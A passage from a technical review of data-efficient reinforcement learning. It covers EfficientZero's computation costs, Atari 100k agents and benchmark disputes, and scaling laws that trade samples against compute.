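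The explanations for individual games are less convincing. Ye and colleagues suggest that the value prefix matters in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and much less in games with frequent rewards, such as Q\*bert. But in their results, removing it lowered the Pong score only from 20.1 to 16.8 and halved the Q\*bert score, from 13,782 to 6,360. In Crazy Climber, the agent did better without it.

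EfficientZero beat the human reference player in 14 of the 26 games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing together supply half of its mean. In some of the other 12 games it was far behind:

| Game | Random play | EfficientZero | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 25 | 97 | 69,571 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,100 | 42,055 |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 1,117 | 7,388 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 296 | 4,335 |
| Alien | 228 | 809 | 7,128 |
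| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 1,281 | 6,952 |

SPR had a much lower average score than EfficientZero but outscored it in nine games, including Frostbite, where SPR scored 1,822 points, and Kangaroo, where it scored 3,276 to EfficientZero's 724.

Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero three times on each game, and the results varied widely. In Asterix the three runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. In Up'n Down they scored 22,718, 8,096 and 20,979, two well above the human score of 11,693 and one below.

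This variation matters for the claim of human-level play because the median of 26 games is halfway between the 13th and 14th best. In the published averages these are Pong, at 116 per cent, and Q\*bert, at 102, followed by Freeway at 74. One bad result among the top 14 is therefore enough to bring the median below 100. Grouping the scores by run gives medians of about 116, 91 and 109 per cent, and the second is low because of the bad run in Up'n Down. The mean stays between 192 and 199 per cent in all three. "About human level" describes the median fairly, but three runs are too few to establish that it is above 100. Critics had already raised this problem about earlier Atari 100k results.

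The Freeway score was 21.8 in all three runs, in all three reduced versions and in MuZero Reanalyse. This suggests that every version settled on the same simple strategy and that none of the changes helped find a better one.

A smaller test suggests that the method is not specific to Atari. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero for 100,000 steps on three simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, from camera images alone. It scored 813, 952 and 942, compared with 219, 493 and 542 for MuZero. State SAC, an agent that receives the exact positions and speeds of the simulated objects, scored 835, 746 and 746. Ye and colleagues had to divide each continuous action into five fixed settings, which becomes impractical when a robot has many joints. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, 2024) later extended the method to continuous actions.

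### Counting the playouts

Training an agent for 100,000 steps took seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours per game. Three runs on each of the 26 games would take about 91 GPU-days. Ye and colleagues name Reanalyse as the main bottleneck. Judging by the number of playouts, little of the work went into playing.

EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates, the last 20,000 of them after it has stopped collecting data. Each update draws 256 sequences of six consecutive states from the buffer, and each state needs a policy target from a 50-playout search.

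| Work | Calculation | Playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | 100,000 × 50 | 5 million |
| New policy targets | 120,000 × 256 × 6 × 50 | 9.2 billion |
| New value targets | the same number of searches | 9.2 billion |

The second row is one per cent too high, because EfficientZero reuses the stored search for that share of its policy targets. OpenDILab's code confirms the factor of six, since it searches the starting state and every later state in the sequence. In that code, the searches for value targets are optional, and turning them off means running the network once per state instead. A training run therefore takes 9 billion playouts without those searches and 18 billion with them.

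Over 28 GPU-hours, the lower figure works out to about 90,000 playouts per second on each GPU, and the higher one to about 180,000. Both are plausible, since Braun's chess program reached about 58,000 with a much larger network. The count excludes gradient updates and the runs of the representation function that turn screens into hidden states.

Even by the lower figure, reanalysis used over 1,800 times as many playouts as choosing actions did. In the equation C = D × (g + σu), with work measured in playouts, D is 100,000, g is 50, σ is 1.2 and u is at least 76,800, so σu is at least about 92,000 and g makes up at most about 0.05 per cent of the total. Almost all of EfficientZero's computation therefore goes into learning from samples, whereas almost all of AlphaZero's and KataGo's went into making them.

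Ye and colleagues ran EfficientZero and MuZero Reanalyse with the same settings. EfficientZero's consistency loss and value prefix add only small networks, and the version without the off-policy correction does not need a second set of searches. That version had a median of 83.6 per cent, compared with 22.7 for MuZero Reanalyse, from the same number of steps and probably about the same computation. At this budget, the consistency loss and value prefix improved both sample efficiency and compute efficiency. The extra searches for value targets doubled the reanalysis for what seems to be a small gain.

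EfficientZero may also compare well with DeepMind's Reanalyse program. In its 2021 run with 20 million frames, Reanalyse made a billion searches per game with a much larger network and reached a median score of 127 per cent. EfficientZero used a fiftieth of the frames, made at most 370 million searches and took 28 GPU-hours, while Reanalyse took about a week on a V100. But Reanalyse's median covers 57 games, including hard ones that Atari 100k leaves out, so the two scores are not equivalent.

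### Comparisons with DQN and the original MuZero

DQN's run of 200 million frames is usually said to take 9.5 days on one GPU, and Schrittwieser and colleagues list ten days for Rainbow, its improved successor. DQN's 9.5 days amount to 228 GPU-hours, about eight times as many as EfficientZero used. If the two played at a similar level, EfficientZero's saving in compute would be real, though far smaller than its 500-fold saving in frames.

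GPU-hours are misleading here, however. DQN plays one game and, with its usual settings, makes one update with 32 samples after every four steps, so 50 million steps involve 400 million training samples. If training on a sample takes as much computation as about four network runs, including one for its target, DQN needs roughly 1.65 billion runs in total. By a rough count of multiplications, one EfficientZero playout takes about as much arithmetic as one run of DQN's network, so EfficientZero's 9 to 18 billion playouts take about 6 to 11 times as much arithmetic as DQN's runs.

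By this estimate, EfficientZero did more arithmetic than DQN but still finished in fewer GPU-hours. Its GPUs were newer, and it could keep them busier because it searches many stored states in one large batch. DQN's small batches and single game leave a GPU idle most of the time. A modern implementation of DQN with many parallel games would take much less than 9.5 days, so the eightfold difference reflects hardware and software more than the algorithms.

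Ye and colleagues also compare EfficientZero's training on four GPUs with MuZero's, which they say took 64 TPUs for 12 hours per game, or 768 TPU-hours. With the 40 TPUs given in the original MuZero paper, the total would be 480 TPU-hours. Both figures are far above EfficientZero's 28 GPU-hours, but the chips differ, and MuZero finished far above the human level. A fair comparison would need the amount of computation MuZero had used when it first passed the human level, which nobody has reported.

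### Other people's attempts

Gigglebit Studios' *EfficientZero Remastered*, an independent project to stabilise the training, spent about $50 on each trained model. A run took one to two days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, with 32 processor cores. That is longer than the paper's seven hours, as the studio notes, but the total of 24 to 48 GPU-hours is not far from the paper's 28. The studio suspects that the processor cores were the bottleneck, since the tree search keeps them busy while the GPU runs the network.

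Their agents did very well in Breakout but generally did not match the published scores. They mention differences in hardware and software and selective reporting in research papers as possible reasons. *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)* describes a version that worked on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but struggled to learn Atari games in a reasonable time. Both attempts suggest that the published results depend on implementation details, though neither refutes them.

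Other researchers have worked on the time that reanalysis takes. In *SpeedyZero*, Mei, Gao and colleagues (2023) put playing, reanalysis and training on separate machines and changed the method to allow larger training batches. Their system trained up to 14.5 times faster than EfficientZero, finishing in as little as 35 minutes, with similar sample efficiency. Because it uses more machines at once, it shortens the wait but may not reduce the total computation.

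*ReZero* (2024) reduces the amount of search. It goes through a recorded game backwards, so when it searches a state, it has already searched the next one. The value from the next state's search replaces the playouts that would otherwise explore the recorded action, and the search can focus on the other actions.

A simpler way to save computation would be to play more. Another 100,000 steps would add only 5 million playouts to a run of at least 9 billion, and would double the experience available for updates. Atari 100k doesn't allow this, so EfficientZero's settings show how to learn from scarce data, not how to reach human level with the least computation. More play might not help EfficientZero, though. Gigglebit Studios found that their agents often stopped improving between 75,000 and 100,000 steps, and suggest that a method tuned for so little data may not suit larger amounts.

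## Atari 100k after EfficientZero: larger networks and learned worlds

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

When Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe in 2019, it seemed to learn far faster than agents without a model of the game. Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps to match it in more than half of the 26 games, and over ten times as many in Freeway. In each of 15 rounds, SimPLe played 6,400 real steps, used them to improve its video model, and then trained its policy for at least 800,000 steps inside the model. Errors in predicted frames build up, so the imagined game restarted from a recorded state about every 50 steps.

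The comparison was less fair than it looked because Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps, ten times the benchmark's budget. Kielak (2020) also pointed out, in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, that Rainbow normally makes one update for every four steps, whereas SimPLe's policy trained on 125 imagined steps for every real one. The imagined steps contain no more information about the game than the real steps the world model learned from, so Kielak suspected that the extra training explained SimPLe's gain.

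Kielak let Rainbow make eight updates per step, 32 times as many as usual, and shortened its exploration phase. Its median human-normalised score rose from 2.3 to 20.4 per cent, compared with 10.2 for SimPLe. (Kielak's human reference scores differ from the usual ones, so his percentages don't match those in other tables.) Training took under 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks. Despite Rainbow's higher median, each agent won 13 games, and averaging Kielak's normalised scores gives about 37 per cent for SimPLe and 29 for Rainbow.

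Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides had already reached a similar result with smaller changes in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). Their version of Rainbow made one update per step, added up 20 recorded rewards in its value targets instead of three, and started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was about 25 per cent ahead at 100,000. It trained on 3.2 million replayed samples, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. It also beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, but that comparison used scores from SimPLe's first preprint. Kaiser and colleagues later improved those scores and called the result a draw.

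Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted this outcome. A replay buffer already records exactly what followed each state and action it contains, so a learned model that only predicts those outcomes can at best reproduce them, using more computation. Its errors can also lead to states that never occur in play. In their theoretical analysis, training on such predictions can make value estimates grow without limit, while ordinary replay stays stable. They expected models to be more useful for choosing moves, because an agent that follows a predicted shortcut soon finds out whether it exists. The argument does not cover all of SimPLe's training, since a 50-step imagined game can include actions that the agent never took.

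### BBF: a larger network and many updates

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Mila and the Université de Montréal published BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") in 2023. It relies on replay and chooses each action with a single run of its network, without search. One of its developers explains the main components in the essay *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*.

BBF starts from SPR, the agent whose self-supervised loss resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss, and gives it a much larger network. Large networks often fail in reinforcement learning, particularly when they train many times on a small buffer, because they overfit to that data and gradually lose the ability to learn from new data. BBF therefore resets much of its network at intervals but keeps the replay buffer. After a reset, the network can use all the data collected so far to quickly relearn what it lost,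 without the biases it formed on the first few thousand steps.

The value targets also change during training. At first they add up many recorded rewards, so a reward quickly affects the value estimates for earlier states, but the targets are noisy. Later they include fewer rewards and rely more on the network's own estimate, which has become more accurate by then. The discount factor rises at the same time, which gives distant rewards more weight. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.97 and 74 per cent with 0.997.

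*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a mean score of 224.7 per cent for BBF, a median of 91.7 and an interquartile mean (IQM) of 104.5. The corresponding figures for the data-efficient Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues are 35.0, 18.9 and 18.3. The IQM is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled from every run of every game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) prefers it to the mean because a few very high scores affect it less.

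BBF is thus above human level by two of the three measures and below it by the median. It beat the human reference player in 12 of the 26 games. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, BBF can train on a single A100, whereas EfficientZero used four GPUs for seven hours per game. Because BBF does not search, g is tiny and nearly all of its computation goes into the updates.

### EfficientZero V2: search with any kind of action

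EfficientZero V2 keeps the learned model and the tree search, but it draws a small number of candidate actions from its policy and searches only those, using the Gumbel method. It therefore no longer needs to divide continuous actions into fixed settings, and the same program can play Atari games and control simulated robots.

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2 the best agent on Atari 100k in July 2025. EfficientZero V2 also leads the comparison in *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), with a mean of 242.8 per cent and a median of 128.6. These averages do not quite match the comparison's scores for individual games, which give a mean of about 268 and a median of about 123. The discrepancy does not account for its lead, since averaging the middle half of the 26 games gives about 126 per cent for EfficientZero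 V2 and 108 for BBF. EfficientZero V2 beats the human player in 15 games.

BBF is stronger in some of the games that EfficientZero V2 plays badly. It scored 7,549 in Chopper Command, compared with 1,197 for EfficientZero V2, and 26 in Freeway, where EfficientZero V2 scored 0. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, from November 2026, tests MeanQ-BBF, a version of BBF that combines the estimates of several networks.

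EfficientZero V2's published settings may not suit other games. *Reason to Play* (2026) trained it on a different set of simple video games, searching for good settings separately in each game instead of using the single shared configuration, and added three easy levels at the start.

### Agents that practise in imagination

A third group of agents follows SimPLe in training the policy on play simulated by a learned model. SimPLe's model predicts whole video frames, but in most of the later agents an encoder compresses each screen into a small code, and a second network predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game ends. The policy plays short stretches of the game inside this model and learns from the predicted rewards.

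The agents differ mainly in how they represent and predict the game:

- DreamerV3 uses a recurrent network, which reads the game step by step and carries a memory forward. It has one group of settings for Atari and for quite different tasks.
- IRIS turns each screen into several symbols and predicts them one after another with a transformer. This preserves visual detail but is slow, because one imagined step takes several runs of the network.
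- STORM also uses a transformer but represents each screen with a single token, so an imagined step takes less computation.
- DIAMOND generates actual images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It captures small details well, but Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, notes that it is weak at events that depend on the distant past.

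These agents all get the same two hours of real play but need different amounts of computation to learn from it. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, for example, presents EMERALD, an agent that trains more efficiently than DIAMOND.

The table combines scores from Zhang and colleagues with those in *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces an agent of the same name. TWM is another transformer agent. NASDAQ and MR.Q learn from replay without imagined play. All scores are human-normalised percentages.

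| Agent | Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | replay and search | 242.8 | 128.6 |
| BBF | replay | 224.7 | 91.7 |
| STORM | imagined play | 126.7 | 58.4 |
| DreamerV3 | imagined play | 125 | 49 |
| IRIS | imagined play | 105 | 29 |
| TWM | imagined play | 96 | 51 |
| NASDAQ | replay | 93 | 34 |
| MR.Q | replay | 91 | 40 |

The top of the table fits the prediction of van Hasselt and colleagues fairly well. The best agent uses its model to choose moves, the second uses replay, and those that train on imagined play come after them. But DreamerV3 beats NASDAQ and MR.Q, so replay alone is not enough. BBF combines components chosen for learning from this little data, whereas DreamerV3 uses settings meant for many domains, so the table cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the tuning.

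### When a larger world model helps

These agents use networks of very different sizes, but their results don't show how much size matters. In May 2026, Kim tested the effect of size with a deliberately plain transformer, varying its depth from 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters) and keeping everything else the same. For each of the 26 games, Kim trained the model eight times at each depth on 100,000 recorded steps from that game, then measured how well it predicted unseen steps.

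| Effect of more layers | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve | 12 | Assault, Boxing, Road Runner |
| Predictions get worse beyond a moderate size | 6 | Amidar, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Predictions get worse, then better again | 2 | Pong, Q\*bert |
| Little change | 6 | Freeway, Frostbite, Seaquest |

In Amidar, an 8-layer model predicted new steps better than a 96-layer one, which had memorised the recordings and fitted its training data almost perfectly. In Pong, predictions improved up to 8 layers, became worse between 12 and 48, and were best at 96, a pattern called double descent. A network just large enough to memorise its data tends to fit it erratically, while a much larger one can fit the same data more smoothly.

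Kim then trained single transformers on all 26 games together, the largest with about 1.2 billion parameters. Once these shared models were large enough to fit their training data, making them larger no longer hurt in any game. The variety of games seems to prevent memorisation, much as more data would. However, a model trained on one game predicted that game better than a shared model of the same size.

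Better predictions led to better play. Kim trained policies entirely inside the best single-game models, and the policies' median score was 77 per cent. In Amidar and Q\*bert, policies from a 12-layer model clearly beat those from larger models, and in Demon Attack, policies from a 48-layer model beat those from a 24-layer one, as the prediction errors had suggested. In Kung-Fu Master, model size made no difference.

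The 77 per cent is not comparable with the scores in the earlier table. Kim's scale puts 100 per cent at the level of the expert program that made the recordings, not at human level. That expert had practised for up to about 100 million steps in each game, a thousand times the benchmark's budget. It also chose most of the recorded actions. Kim mixed in random actions with probability

p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5

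where i counts the steps recorded so far. This falls to 40 per cent after 1,000 steps and 20 per cent after 10,000, and the average over the recording is about 9 per cent. The model therefore saw late stages of games that a beginner would not reach in two hours. Kim's experiment shows how much a world model can learn from 100,000 good steps, while a normal Atari 100k agent also has to find those steps itself. Kim leaves that harder case, in which the agent gathers its own data as it improves, to future work.

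### One agent for all 26 games

Mixture-of-World Models (MoW) gathers its own data. Zhang and colleagues trained one MoW agent on all 26 games together, with 100,000 steps in each, and it reached a mean human-normalised score of 110.4 per cent. When they reran STORM, which needs a separate model for every game, its mean was 114.3 per cent.

A simple version of STORM shared across games had failed to learn, because the games look and behave too differently for one network. MoW therefore has 12 image encoders and 12 transformers, called experts. Each game uses one encoder and three experts, followed by a transformer that all the games share. After a short warm-up, MoW assigns encoders according to which games push the network's weights in similar directions. It chooses experts for each game rather than each step, so that each expert processes whole sequences of play.

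MoW's files take up 972.5 megabytes, about half as much as 26 STORM models. It does not reduce the number of samples needed, since every game still takes 100,000 steps, and there is little sign that practice in one game helps in another. Zhang and colleagues found that performance dropped only modestly when they removed the shared transformer, which they attribute to how little the Atari games have in common.

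Boxing, Krull and Gopher account for more than half of MoW's mean. Its median was 37.7 per cent, and it beat the human player in only 8 games. In Demon Attack it scored 173, barely above the 152 of random play, while EfficientZero V2 scored 22,773.

Training took roughly 3.5 hours per game on RTX 4090 cards, or about 91 hours for all 26, though Zhang and colleagues do not say how many cards they used. Most of the computation goes into imagined play. By their settings, the agent updates its policy once per real step, and each update uses 1,024 imagined games of 16 steps, or 16,384 imagined steps for every real one, compared with about 150 in SimPLe. These steps fit into a few hours because the compact codes need far less computation than SimPLe's video frames.

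### Disputes over the benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2021 that most Atari 100k papers used only a few runs per game, which made their medians unreliable. The STORM rerun illustrates the problem. Using the official code and settings, Zhang and colleagues got a median of 42.5 per cent, compared with the original 58.4, and the Private Eye score fell from 7,781 to 100. *NASDAQ* reports, for example, that SPR averaged 180 points in Bank Heist over five runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 34 to 432.

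Many researchers have since adopted the IQM, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended along with intervals and plots that show the whole range of scores. The IQM averages the middle half of all runs, whereas the median depends on the two middle games. But the IQM ignores the worst quarter of runs, so an agent can have an IQM above 100 per cent and still learn nothing in several games. In Private Eye, for example, BBF scored 41 points and the human scored 69,571.

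Another objection is that the benchmark limits samples but not computation, so SimPLe's three weeks of training and the retuned Rainbow's single day count the same if their scores match. The usual reply is that the sample limit stands in for tasks where samples are hard to collect, but that doesn't make the results evidence of compute efficiency. A simple remedy is to report compute alongside scores, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* does by plotting GPU-hours next to the IQM.

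Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, makes a broader criticism. Researchers usually compared new agents for scarce data with Rainbow and its relatives, because these did best with 200 million frames. Korkmaz argues that a ranking with plentiful data does not carry over to scarce data, and supports this with a theoretical result for a simple class of agents. After K games, the reward that such an agent has lost by not playing perfectly grows roughly as

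d√K + √d × I × K

Here d is the number of features the agent uses, and I is the error that remains however long it trains. After 2,500 games, a small agent with d = 9 and I = 0.1 has lost about 1,200, while a large one with d = 36 and I = 0.001 has lost 1,815. After a million games, the small agent has lost 309,000 and the large one 42,000. The order reverses because the small agent learns quickly but keeps making the same errors.

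The formula applies to agents whose value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, and to the tasks that are hardest for them. It proves that rankings can reverse but doesn't show that they do in Atari, so Korkmaz trained seven established agents on Atari 100k. The dueling network of 2016, which separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds, had the best median, 23.0 per cent. C51 was next with 9.4 per cent. C51 and similar agents, which learn the distribution of returns instead of the average, are stronger when data are plentiful.

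Korkmaz then applied this to DrQ, an agent that builds on the dueling network and adds small random changes to its images. The median score its developers reported was 82 per cent higher than data-efficient Rainbow's and 11 per cent higher than the plain dueling network's. When Agarwal and colleagues reran DrQ, it scored lower, and the dueling network beat that result by 15 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the choice of baseline exaggerated some gains, as it had with SimPLe. The ranking is less certain because it depends on the statistic. By mean score, the dueling network reached 29.2 per cent, slightly behind C51 at 31.1 and another old method, Double Q-learning, at 31.7. Korkmaz also used DrQ's settings for all the agents, and C51 might do better with its own.

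Agents designed for two hours of play do not always keep their advantage with more. SimPLe had lost its lead over PPO by 500,000 steps, whereas BBF continues to improve with more data, according to The Decoder. BBF's developers also tested it on the 29 games that Atari 100k leaves out, which matters because Korkmaz objects that the benchmark's selection favours agents similar to SimPLe and Rainbow. On all 55 games, BBF roughly matched agents that had trained on 500 times as much data.

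## Buying fewer samples with more computation, and the reverse

BBF makes many updates per sample because Atari 100k limits samples but not computation. When no benchmark sets such a limit, a designer can choose the updates-to-data ratio σ freely. Rybkin and colleagues measured how σ affects the number of samples and the amount of computation an agent needs to reach a fixed score.

The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), four from OpenAI Gym and one from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on a GPU. Each suite had its own agent, and all three agents learn a value function from a replay buffer without search.

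### What an extra update saves

The best batch size and learning rate depend on σ. An agent that trains often on the same data overfits more when its batches are large, and a high learning rate makes it lose the ability to fit new targets. Rybkin and colleagues therefore looked for the best values of both settings at each σ. In DMC the best batch size was proportional to σ^−0.47, so an agent with eight times as many updates per sample should use batches about 2.7 times smaller. Its training computation per sample then triples instead of growing eightfold.

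With these settings, the number of samples D fell as a power law towards a floor:

DMC: D = D_min × (1 + (σ / 0.45)^−0.74)

Gym: D = D_min × (1 + (σ / 4.02)^−0.69)

D_min is the number of samples the agent would need even with unlimited updates, and it differs from task to task. The computation for the updates is

C_train = 10 × N × B × σ × D

N is the number of parameters in the value network, B is the batch size, and 10 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each sample.

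The trade-off between samples and computation is better in Gym than in DMC. By these formulas, raising σ from 1 to 8 in DMC cuts the samples needed by 28 per cent and multiplies the training computation by 2.2. In Gym, the same change cuts the samples by 55 per cent and multiplies the computation by 1.8. Because of the floor, a DMC agent can cut the samples it needs at σ = 1 by at most 36 per cent, however often it trains.

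To test the Gym fit, Rybkin and colleagues left out either the two lowest or the two highest values of σ and predicted the results at those values from the rest. Their graphs show good agreement, but they give no error figure. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives error figures for a similar formula. The predicted number of samples was off by an average of 10 per cent for the settings used in the fit and 18 per cent for settings outside their range.

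### The price of a sample

A designer who wants to keep both samples and computation low has to express them in one unit. Rybkin and colleagues add them up as a budget

F = C_train + δ × D

The term δ measures what one sample requires beyond the training computation, expressed in units of computation. The budget has the same form as the earlier equation C = D × (g + σu), with δ replacing g. For a simulator, δ can be g, the computation needed to generate one sample. For a robot, δ also has to cover motor time, repairs and human supervision.

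The cheetah task shows how the price determines the best ratio. Its fitted values are D_min = 350,000 and B = 565 × σ^−0.47, and the network has 4.92 million parameters, so one update at σ = 1 takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. The table gives the formulas' results at two prices, all for the same score, with computation in units of 10¹⁶ operations.

| σ | Samples | Training computation | Budget at δ = 10¹⁰ | Budget at δ = 10¹¹ |
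|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 891,000 | 1.19 | 2.08 | 10.09 |
| 0.5 | 674,000 | 1.30 | **1.97** | 8.03 |
| 1 | 544,000 | 1.51 | 2.06 | 6.95 |
| 2.5 | 448,000 | 2.03 | 2.47 | **6.51** |
| 8 | 392,000 | 3.28 | 3.67 | 7.19 |

At the lower price, a sample costs about a third as much as an update, and the cheapest choice is one update for every two samples. At the higher price, the cheapest choice is five updates for every two samples, which takes a third fewer samples but 56 per cent more training computation. Setting σ to 8 when samples are cheap costs nearly twice the minimum, and setting it to 0.5 when they are expensive costs 23 per cent more than the minimum.

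Both prices come from published work on this task. Rybkin and colleagues used 10¹⁰ for all of DMC, chosen so that the budget would follow running time. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, used 10¹¹ for the cheetah. They calculate the price from the timing of an actual run:

δ ≈ training operations per second / environment steps per second

δ is roughly the training computation that the machine could have done in the time of one environment step. If training runs at 10¹³ operations per second and the simulator takes 100 steps per second, δ is 10¹¹. A simulator that takes 100,000 steps per second lowers δ to 10⁸. A faster training chip raises δ, because it could do more computation in the time each step takes. Even among the simulated tasks of Fu and colleagues, δ ranged from 5 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹².

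Rybkin and colleagues count the computation for training the value network but not the policy network, an omission that matters at low ratios. By their approximation, which treats the two networks as equally large, a policy update takes slightly more computation than a value update. With one policy update per sample, the formula leaves out more than half of the training computation at σ = 1. Including it would add a fixed amount of computation per sample, which favors collecting fewer samples and doing more updates on each, so the best ratios are probably somewhat higher than in the table.

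Rybkin and colleagues also found that the best ratio falls as the target score and the budget rise. In DMC, σ is roughly proportional to F^−0.53, so an agent with ten times the budget should make about a third as many updates per sample. They print the same coefficients for Gym, possibly by mistake, but the Isaac Gym task gave a similar exponent of −0.57. At least for these agents, a larger share of the budget should go to new samples as the budget grows.

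### More updates or a larger network

Extra computation can also go into a larger network. Fu and colleagues varied both the ratio and the network size and fitted

D = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

Each term shrinks more and more slowly, so it is usually better to increase both σ and N than only one. In their fit for seven DMC tasks of medium difficulty, an agent with σ = 1 and a million parameters needs about 1.09 million samples. With 16 times as much computation per sample, it needs 650,000 if σ rises to 16, 860,000 if the network is 16 times as large, and 560,000 if both increase fourfold. Total computation is proportional to σ × N × D, so the last option also uses the least computation of the three.

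Fu and colleagues tested the recommendation in new runs with equal computation budgets. Raising only σ required 26 per cent more samples on average than following the fitted mix, and enlarging only the network required 11 per cent more. A larger network also has a practical advantage, because most of its extra work can run in parallel, unlike extra updates.

A small network cannot represent different situations separately, so fitting the value target for one situation disturbs its estimates for others. The targets depend partly on these estimates, so they become less accurate too. With a large batch, the network fits these poor targets more closely, and its errors on unseen data can grow. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting, after temporal difference (TD) learning, in which a network learns from its own later estimates.

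One experiment tested this explanation by training an extra network only to copy the main network's targets. When the main network was small, even a large copy did badly on unseen data, whereas a smaller copy did well when the main network was large. The quality of the targets was therefore the main problem, and enlarging the network that produces them also makes larger batches usable.

Two things slightly weaken the case for large networks. First, Fu and colleagues leave the batch size out of their measure of computation, because a GPU handles the samples of a batch in parallel. Their larger networks also used larger batches, so a full count of operations would favour these networks less. Second, even with at least 50 repetitions of every setting on a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, they could not predict the best σ and N for a given budget. They could predict the total computation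 much better, because many combinations did almost equally well. They advise starting with a larger network and only slightly more updates.

### Scaling laws without reuse

On-policy agents such as PPO reuse their data so little that there is hardly any room to vary σ, so the main question is how to divide computation between a larger network and more samples. Hilton, Tang and Schulman studied this tradeoff in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). The agent's score was difficult to use because it can stay flat for a long time and then jump when the agent finds a new source of reward. They replaced it with intrinsic performance, the least training computation needed to reach that score.

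This makes compute efficiency the unit of measurement. If a score can be reached with 10¹⁵ operations and an agent used 2 × 10¹⁵, it was half as efficient as it could have been. But Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that a measure defined by computation cannot predict how well an agent will play with a given amount of computation.

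Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Elo ratings instead. Their agents play alone, so they had each pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score as a win. They trained A2C, a simple on-policy agent, on two games that generate new levels at random, Starpilot (a shooting game) and Craftax (a survival game). Total computation, C, is the computation per frame, M, times the number of frames. The best value of M grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the total computation, the best choice would therefore be a network that uses about 2.7 times as much computation per frame, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames.

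Zheng and colleagues fitted lines to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and found that each tenfold increase in computation added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. When they extended the lines to 10¹⁹ operations, the agents came out about 80 points below the prediction in both games, a modest error for an extrapolation by a factor of 100. A gap of that size corresponds to winning 39 per cent of games against an opponent of the predicted strength.

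The large Craftax run reached 54.0 per cent of the maximum reward using 135 billion frames. The best earlier published agent reached 20.6 per cent using 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues used so many frames because they wanted the best result for their computation, regardless of how much data it took. The comparison does not show that their agent was more compute-efficient, since the scores differ and they do not report how much computation the earlier agent used.

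Craftax also produced an exception to the trend. The larger of two networks performed better at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations, but the smaller one performed better at 3 × 10¹⁴. In this middle stage, the agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, although fighting also earns reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect that swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same computation. They doubt that one scaling law can hold for every environment.

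In self-play, the score is already an Elo rating. Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and, according to Zheng and colleagues, found that their Elo rises predictably with training computation and that this relationship changes predictably with the size of the game. In principle, a researcher can therefore use runs on small boards, which need less computation, to estimate how much a larger board will need.

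### Thousands of environments on one GPU

The fastest simulators take very little time to generate each sample. Older setups ran one copy of the environment on each processor core and sent the results to a GPU for training. Isaac Gym, from 2021, also simulates the physics on the GPU, so thousands of copies of a robot can move at the same time and the data can stay on the chip. PureJaxRL goes further by compiling the environment and the agent into one GPU program. For Isaac Gym, Rybkin and colleagues set δ, the weight of a sample relative to compute, at 10⁴, a millionth of the value they used for DMC, and tested ratios from one update per 1,024 samples down to one per 65,536.

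PPO suited this hardware well because discarding each batch matters little when the simulator can replace it almost immediately. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO with 2,048 parallel environments often reached strong scores on DMC tasks sooner than SAC, which reuses old samples, and TD-MPC2, which also plans with a learned model. PPO is the least sample-efficient of the three, yet its lead was especially clear in the cheetah task and in a task where a finger spins an object. But SAC and TD-MPC2 ran with their default settings, so part of PPO's lead reflects the parallel environments rather than the algorithm.

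Parallel simulation can also help methods with replay buffers. Parallel Q-Learning (PQL), the agent in the Isaac Gym experiments, showed this in 2023 by combining many environments with large batches. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) reported a similar observation with PQN, for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) simplified the approach for humanoid robots. It makes two to eight updates for every 128 to 4,096 new samples, each on a batch of 32,768.

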